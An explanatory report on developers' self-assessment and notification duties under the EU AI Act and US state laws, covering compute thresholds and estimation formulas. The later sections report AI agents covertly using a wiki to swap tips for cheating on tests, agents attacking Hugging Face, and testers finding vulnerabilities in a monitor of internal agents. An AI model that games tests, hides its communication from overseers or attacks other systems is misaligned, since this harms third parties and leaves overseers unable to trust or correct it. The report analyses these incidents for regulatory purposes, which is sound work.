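# Developer self-assessment and notification duties for frontier AI models

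## How the law comes to rely on developers to report their own models

Developer self-assessment and notification duties require the company that builds a highly capable AI model to determine whether a law covers the model and, in some jurisdictions, to tell a regulator that it does. The clearest example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), adopted in 2024. A company whose model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. California and New York have also passed laws on the most capable models, but there developers determine whether they are covered and publish accounts of how they handle severe risks. Other areas of law already used self-assessment before these AI laws. Companies planning a merger calculate whether they are large enough to need clearance, and online platforms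 in the EU count their own users.

The AI Act uses "provider" for the firm that trains a model and puts it on the market, while the US state laws use "developer" for broadly the same role. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

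### General-purpose models and training compute

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of other systems and applications. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, has the current wording of this and the Act's other definitions. A model that can translate a letter, write a computer program and summarise a contract fits the definition, but one that only reads X-rays does not. Marcelin's examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral.

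The model is distinct from the product that people use. The European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act explain that a model becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is a model inside it. One model can be built into thousands of products, so a flaw in it can spread much further than a flaw in a single product. A company generally cannot avoid the rules by keeping its model to itself and selling only the chatbot. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a provider that builds its model into its own system and offers that system on the market has generally placed the model on the market too.

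Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page gives a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

FLOP stands for floating-point operation. A model of this kind consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, measures how far the predictions were from the truth, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. All of this is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as an integer scaled by an exponent, much as scientists write 3.2 × 10^8. Under Article 3, any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers counts as one floating-point operation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to make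 the model. Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, but it measures speed in operations per second.

The Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A processor that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach it, while ten thousand such processors working together would take less than twelve days.

Legislators who want to single out the most capable models have no agreed scale for measuring capability. Scores on standard tests (benchmarks) depend on how the tester prompts the model and which tools it can use. Developers can train towards particular tests, and new models soon outgrow them. Tests also require a finished model. Training compute avoids most of these problems. It is a single number, and a developer has a good idea of it before training starts because the developer must book the chips in advance. Compute has also tracked capability fairly well. Researchers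 have found that a language model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as developers increase model size, data and compute together. Because training at this scale is expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without a separate exemption. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, describe training compute only as one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do.

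The compute threshold becomes a worse approximation of capability over time. Better training methods get more capability from the same number of operations, and more efficient chips let more developers afford any given number. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the 10^25 figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's page on the obligations describes the threshold as under review.

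### The systemic-risk category

The Act has two tiers. Every general-purpose model carries some duties, and a smaller group, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", carries more. Two definitions in Article 3 mark out the upper tier:

- High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models.
- Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale through the products that use the model.

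In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks more plainly, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time or from other models with an equivalent impact.

Under the current text of Article 51, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

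The capability test alone compares a model with the most advanced models, and these keep changing. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 would be unremarkable now. To apply the test, a developer would have to rank its model against rivals' models that it has never been able to examine closely. The presumption relies instead on compute, which a developer can count from its own records. Compute is only a rough measure of capability, however. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the tier, and a model below it may still have high-impact capabilities.

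Under the capability test, a model enters the tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and the duties follow from that. No EU official has to act or even know about the model. Because the model's legal status depends on facts inside the company, legislators made the company responsible for reporting them.

### Three ways into a regulated category

Laws on highly capable models use three routes into their regulated categories, and the routes differ in who has to act first.

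Under a notification duty, the developer works out that its model meets the legal condition and tells the regulator. The AI Act mainly uses this approach. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also from the European Commission, describes providers as having to notify when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. Developers largely plan compute in advance, so they can know that a model will meet the condition, and owe the notification, before the model is finished.

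California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) has developers check themselves against thresholds in the statute, but doesn't require them to notify the regulator of the result. A developer that concludes it is large enough must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. If a developer concludes that it falls below the thresholds, it publishes no framework, and outsiders have to work out whether that conclusion was right.

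The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk without waiting for the developer to notify it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission has said in its answers to common questions that a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could in principle use this power for a model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP that turned out to be unusually good at carrying out long tasks alone. It can also designate a model that a developer should have reported but did not.

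The power to designate models only partly frees the Commission from relying on developers. Under Article 52, the Commission can designate an unnotified model only once it "becomes aware" of it. This is not a great obstacle when the model is on public sale, but the compute figure and the results of internal tests are harder to obtain from outside. Designation therefore works better as a backstop to notification than as a replacement for it.

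### What a developer gains by staying out

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer avoids all four duties if its model stays below the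 threshold, or if it persuades the Commission that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

The Act exempts developers from the documentation duties if they publish their model's parameters and related information under a free and open-source licence. Such developers based outside the EU are also exempt from having to appoint a representative there. Neither exemption covers a model with systemic risk, so an open developer whose model is classified that way takes on these duties as well as the ones that apply to all such models.

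Most of the large developers have chosen to comply through a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drew up. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Developers outside the Code still have the same duties and must show the Commission some other adequate means of meeting them.

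### The EU timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, including notification, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. In the year between, a developer that failed to notify was breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine it. The AI Office spent that year receiving information from developers and holding what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It still regards these dialogues as its first tool. Where they are not enough, the Commission can now demand information, seek access to a model to evaluate it, require developers to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model taken off the market.

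Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, which is eight months away as of December 2026. The cut-off date can look arbitrary in individual cases. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the two-year grace period.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The regulation was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The list of changes in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no amendments to Articles 51 to 55, which cover the classification rules, the notification procedure and the duties of providers. The three August dates for general-purpose models are also unchanged.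 The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, to December 2027 and August 2028. Timetables from before July 2026 are therefore out of date for high-risk systems but still correct for general-purpose models.

The compute threshold can change without another amendment of that kind. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself, when the state of the art makes this necessary. The act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

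## What developers know that regulators do not

The gap between what developers know and what regulators can find out is wider for some facts than for others. Outsiders can estimate the scale of the training run behind many released models, but can learn almost nothing about a model that a company uses only in-house.

### Training compute

A developer has logs of its training runs, which record the chips it used, how long they ran and how busy they were. Outsiders have to reconstruct the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* page describes three methods:

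- From the hardware, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed that real runs reach, typically 30 to 50%. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.
- From the model's design, Epoch counts operations. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data.
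- From test scores, Epoch fits a curve to models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would explain another model's scores.

The hardware and design methods need facts that developers used to publish. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. That often leaves only test scores, which give the least reliable estimates. When Epoch AI used test scores to estimate the compute of models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above it. Epoch does not use this method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length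 before answering. It gives no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and infers only from their performance and their developers' hardware that they probably passed 10^25.

Epoch gives each estimate a 90% confidence interval, which extends a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates it labels "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Even a confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have a true value of 7 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. The imprecision matters much less for the largest models. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a wide range that is entirely above the threshold. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. The developers' own records would show which of those 22, if any, had crossed it.

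Regulators who monitor a data centre can use its size to estimate the most a developer could train there, but not to find out what it did train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

### Data, unreleased versions and internal use

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have generated. Epoch AI reported, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, that generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. The AI Act counts this compute towards a model's total, but Epoch's estimates leave it out. For a model that relied heavily on synthetic data, the public estimate can therefore be lower than the legal figure, and outsiders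 have no good way to tell by how much.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, raises a similar difficulty. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities, and training it took only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Someone who examines the small model from outside may not know whether the developer used a teacher, or which one.

Developers also hold many versions of a model that never reach the public. Epoch AI's database contains only publicly known models, usually added some time after training has finished. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that it also counts a base model and the variants built from it as one model, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The EU duty to notify can arise before training ends, when such a database may have no entry to compare with the notification.

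The experiments behind a model are even harder to see. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. But it thought that developing GPT-5 had probably taken more compute overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Such figures indicate the scale of a company's experiments, but not their results.

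Outsiders know least about internal deployment, when a company uses a model within its own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders can learn about a released model from user complaints, press coverage, and tests by researchers and competitors. These sources don't exist for a model used only internally. Such a model may also be riskier, since companies often run versions that comply with any request and let them change code or start training runs.

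*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that a developer could answer from its own records, such as how long models run without a human steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Outsiders have only limited information. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. The figure indicates how fast internal use is growing, but not what the agents are doing or who checks their work.

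### Test results and the effort behind them

Anyone with access to a released model can run standard tests on it, but for unreleased models the regulator depends on whatever results the developer chooses to share. Even published results can omit details that change their meaning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and amended the accompanying *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days later. The amendment clarified which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training, and how one test, which tempts the model to misbehave, related to that training. It also warned more fully that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. The relationship between tests and training matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere.

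Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, through better prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. A test score shows only that the model can do at least that well under the conditions the tester tried. Epoch's article with Google DeepMind staff compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which Epoch believes share the same base model. GPT-4o answered 48% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, and o1 77%, after further training that probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. Testing the base model alone would have badly underestimated what the developer could get from it. Outsiders can sometimes show that a published score was too low by beating it, but only for models they can use. They generally cannot tell how much time or money the developer spent on elicitation.

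### Hiding, not knowing and measuring favourably

A regulator may lack a fact because the developer hides it, does not know it either, or has measured it in a way that suits the company. These problems need different remedies. Penalties can discourage hiding, but they do little when the developer does not know the fact.

In a recent case, OpenAI appears to have hidden what its agents were doing on a German website. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents spent about two months using a largely dormant programming wiki to swap tips for cheating on tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September 2026, after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured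 employees and did not say when it had learned of the incident. The researchers noted that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, which they took as a sign that staff had found out. The evidence that OpenAI knew well before it spoke is strong but circumstantial.

OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events, and this is partly true. The EU Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report on a separate incident, RubyGems, and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Reporting an incident and notifying the Commission of a model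 are different duties, but both depend on a company to disclose something that perhaps no one else knows.

OpenAI itself may not have known what was happening for the first weeks. In a letter to the company, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites. The evidence that developers miss flaws in their own safeguards is firmer. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways past safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had built.

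Users can also discover capabilities after release by connecting a model to new tools. Epoch gives the example of Claude Code, where access to external tools and databases makes the underlying Claude model a far more capable programmer without further training. A developer's honest report on release day can be out of date within months.

Favourable measurement is harder to prove, because the developer often sets the standard too. In an earlier article, Nolan (2026) covered a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken California's law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, saying that its safety framework was ambiguous and that a statement in the model's safety report clarified it. Whichever side is right, OpenAI wrote the framework, applied it to its own model and then decided what it meant.

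Kwon and Casper find similar latitude in the EU's Code of Practice, under which signatories must update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially but judge for themselves which changes are material. A company that adjusts an internal model every day could call each change minor, even if the changes together made the model much more capable.

### Why a developer might notify, or not

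A developer that notifies takes on the four systemic-risk duties, invites closer scrutiny and gives up some secrecy. Charnock and colleagues note that details about a new model could alert competitors to a training run well before release, and that admitting to limited human oversight could attract attention from regulators and the press. Competitors who learn of a training run might speed up their own work.

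However, a developer that notifies has met its legal duty and knows which rules apply to its model. One that does not notify risks designation by the Commission and a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign the Code of Practice receive more trust, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and must give more detail. This benefit comes from signing rather than notifying, so Meta, which has not signed, has less to gain from notifying. Christoph also describes the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small, which lowers the chance that it will find a missing notification on its own.

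A developer gains little by not notifying the regulator about a famous model far above the threshold, because everyone already assumes the law covers it. Not notifying is more tempting for models near the threshold and models that never leave the company, where outsiders are least able to contradict the developer.

### The arguments over self-reporting

EU legislators' main argument for self-reporting, given in *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act, is that developers plan their compute in advance and so can notify before a model is finished. Early notice gives the AI Office time to prepare and lets the developer start talking to it. The legislators stressed early notice for open-source models, because the rules may be harder to enforce once anyone can download the model.

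Self-reporting also takes little effort. A developer can read its training compute from its logs, while Epoch, with considerable effort, can often estimate it only to within a factor of ten. Researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind point out that compute can be audited after training, so a developer that reports a false figure risks someone later checking it against the records. Charnock and colleagues defend broader disclosure by developers. They think companies can manage most of the commercial risk by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators through secure channels.

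The wiki incident offers some evidence that a legal duty makes a difference. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and two members of the US Congress then asked whether it knew of similar cases. The wiki incident had already happened by then, but one of the two, Pat Ryan, said that the company had refused to answer. The Commission, by contrast, did receive a report on the wiki incident, as The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) confirmed. The comparison is imperfect because the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, concluded that voluntary disclosure has limits and that US law should require companies to make such incidents public. His proposal would still rely on developers to report.

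Kwon and Casper object to regulators' reliance on developers for information. Regulators need to know a model's compute, capabilities and uses to decide whether a law covers it, but often cannot demand that information until they have shown that it does. The problem is less severe in the EU, where the Commission can question any provider of a general-purpose model and demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. But the Commission still has to know what to ask about. Kwon and Casper also criticise the California and New York laws for requiring only summaries of internal risk assessments, which leaves officials to take a company's description at face value. Erben and colleagues make a related criticism of compute thresholds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), finding that the EU, the US and a third jurisdiction all relied on self-reported figures, with no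 independent technical means of verifying them.

Blumenthal concludes from the OpenAI incidents that Congress should require independent audits. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, warned in Nolan's article on the wiki that outside groups that depend on a company for access have reason to stay on good terms with it.

In much of this disagreement, the two sides have different kinds of information in mind. The defenders' best example is the compute count, a recorded number that someone can check later. Most of the critics' examples involve judgements, such as whether an incident was serious or a change was material. If a company judges wrongly and files nothing, officials may never learn that it made a judgement they could question.

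Regulators need not rely on developers alone for information about compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Lennart Heim and other researchers that cloud companies report how much compute each developer consumes. Regulators could then spot a developer that had trained a model above the threshold without notifying them. This would work less well for Google, which owns its data centres. It would also not show how thoroughly a developer had tested its model or what the model was doing inside the company.

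## Estimating training compute, the number that triggers the EU duty

A compute count is easier to check than a judgement about risk, but two people working from the same logs can still reach different totals if they disagree about which computation to include. The AI Act gives only general guidance on this. Under Recital 111, the total includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training (the first long run on a very large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (shorter, later training on selected examples).

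The detailed rules for estimating training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### What developers must count

As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly changes its parameters. That covers pre-training, fine-tuning and other post-training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces what worked. Post-training used to take relatively little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that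 fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, post-training took about 20% of the total training compute.

Developers must also count the compute they use to generate synthetic data, unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100.

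The annex lists several kinds of compute that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations, adversarial testing and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what the staff learned from them;
- training the parent model used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
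- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

Safety testing is on this list, but safety training is not, because it changes the model's parameters. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes exempting work that only reduces risks to society, so that counting its compute does not discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against this because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate.

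Training compute used after release also counts toward the threshold. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and asks developers to keep monitoring total compute. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold months later through further training.

### The two formulas

Developers may use any estimation method. The annex describes two, which closely match the hardware and design methods that Epoch AI uses from outside. The hardware-based formula is:

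**C = N × L × H × U**

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L their running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation, the share of that speed that the chips achieve.

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

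For the architecture-based method, the annex gives an approximation that suits large language models of the standard design:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The short formula ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but this usually matters little. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation.

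The short formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. EngGPT2, from the Italian company Engineering Group, has 16 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion at a time, and it trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP with all the parameters and 4.5 × 10^22 with only the active ones. The company's hardware-based figure for pre-training is 5.5 × 10^22 (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026, *EngGPT2*), which supports using the active parameters. Erben and colleagues also recommend this. The annex's approximation is only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for each token.

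Whichever method a developer uses, it must believe its estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, and it should document its assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers often have to estimate before training has finished. A developer that estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 10^25, the threshold, and still be within the margin. Under the guidelines, developers should compare the estimate itself with the threshold, not the upper end of the margin.

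### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 4,096 chips for 40 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and average utilisation is 50%. Forty days is 3,456,000 seconds, so:

C = 4,096 × 3,456,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer that has used about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold of 10^25. If it then uses another 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP on post-training and on generating synthetic data that it keeps private, the total becomes about 1.06 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission.

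The result depends heavily on utilisation. The table keeps everything else the same, including the 3.5 × 10^24 for later work.

| Average utilisation | Pre-training alone (FLOP) | With post-training and synthetic data (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 6.4 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 8.5 × 10^24 | 1.20 × 10^25 |
| 75% | 1.06 × 10^25 | 1.41 × 10^25 |

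Pre-training alone crosses the threshold at about 71% utilisation. That would be unusually high, since Erben and colleagues put the normal range for language models at 20 to 60%. Total training compute crosses it at about 46%, near the middle of that range. A developer's estimate of the total therefore falls just below the threshold if it assumes 45% utilisation and above it if it assumes 50%.

### Distilled and merged models

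When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, it counts the compute used to train the small model and the compute the large model uses to generate private training data for it, but not the compute used to train the large model. If training the large model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating the private data took 5 × 10^23 and training the small model took 2 × 10^24, the small model's total is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold.

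Casper and colleagues regard the omission of teacher models' training compute as the most serious loophole in compute accounting. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the company's more powerful R1, although the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. They note that the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models. The final version does not. Leaving them out is practical because, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably measure how much of the compute behind a helper model ends up as better data for the model it helps. Counting a teacher in full would also put every student above the threshold, however small or weak. But leaving the teacher out altogether ignores that a student can keep much of its teacher's ability.

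Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one. The Commission takes the stricter approach of having developers add up the compute behind all the models they combine, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would total 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think this sum can exaggerate what the merged model can do. For models assembled into a mixture of experts, they would count only the largest component, though they admit that a developer could use that rule to hide compute.

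The annex does not explain how to count compute when merged models share an ancestor. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 1.5 × 10^24 each, and merges them. Counting the base once, as Erben and colleagues recommend, gives 7 × 10^24. Counting it for each version gives 1.1 × 10^25. Counting it once is more sensible, because the developer performed the base training only once.

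### When a firm modifies someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model.

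If the original model took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a firm modifying it would become a provider only if it used more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its documentation duties would then cover only the modification. But if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The firm must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, even if its own work used less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach this level.

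A modifier often does not know how much compute the original model took. If it cannot estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold in place of a third of the original's compute. This substitute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The original will normally be above the legal threshold, so the substitute is usually lower, and therefore stricter, than a third of the true figure, which gives modifiers a reason to make an estimate.

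A recent case shows that estimating the original model's compute, rather than treating it as unknown, can decide whether a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B in a final training run of three weeks, with no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. At a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip in the common 16-bit format, the run could have used at most 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and at normal utilisation between 3 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23. The original model has about 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3, the original took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the limit for the modification is a third of that, 1.2 × 10^24. At normal utilisation the run falls below this limit, so on these rough figures Thomson Reuters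 is not the provider of a new model. If it had treated Alibaba's figure as unknowable, and the original was not a systemic-risk model, the limit would have been 3.3 × 10^22, and the run would have far exceeded it.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap near the main threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but ordinarily neither would have to notify, because the second company used less than a third of the original amount. A single company doing the same work would have to add the two figures together. The Commission could still find that the second company had changed the model significantly, because the one-third figure is only an indicator. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the Commission looks at who controls the parameters to determine who modified it. *Defining AI Models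 and AI Systems* (2026) traces some of the remaining uncertainty to the guidelines' lack of a clear definition of a model, which makes it unclear whether the rules cover certain modified models.

### Where honest estimates differ, and what a developer could choose

Even careful estimators disagree about utilisation, because it varies during training. Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured an average of 21% in EngGPT2's pre-training, 14% when they trained it on long texts and 8% in the next stage. With these measurements, the whole project took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If they had applied the 50% that the Commission uses in its examples to all 250,000 chip-hours, they would have got 1.4 × 10^23, which is above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The term can also mislead, because monitoring software often reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to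 100% while the chip does only a fraction of the arithmetic it is capable of.

A chip's peak speed, in operations per second, is typically twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. An estimator who measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak but multiplies it by the 16-bit peak will report half the true figure.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide what to count, because most of the compute can go into producing the attempts from which the model learns. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so an estimate that covered only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, and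 the Commission's general rule seems to include both, but the annex does not mention this kind of training by name.

Even with good data, the two methods give different estimates. The difference averaged a factor of 1.4 across the 23 models for which Erben and colleagues could compare them. They recommended that developers calculate both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), partly because a large gap would alert regulators to a mistake or an omission. The Commission instead lets developers choose one method.

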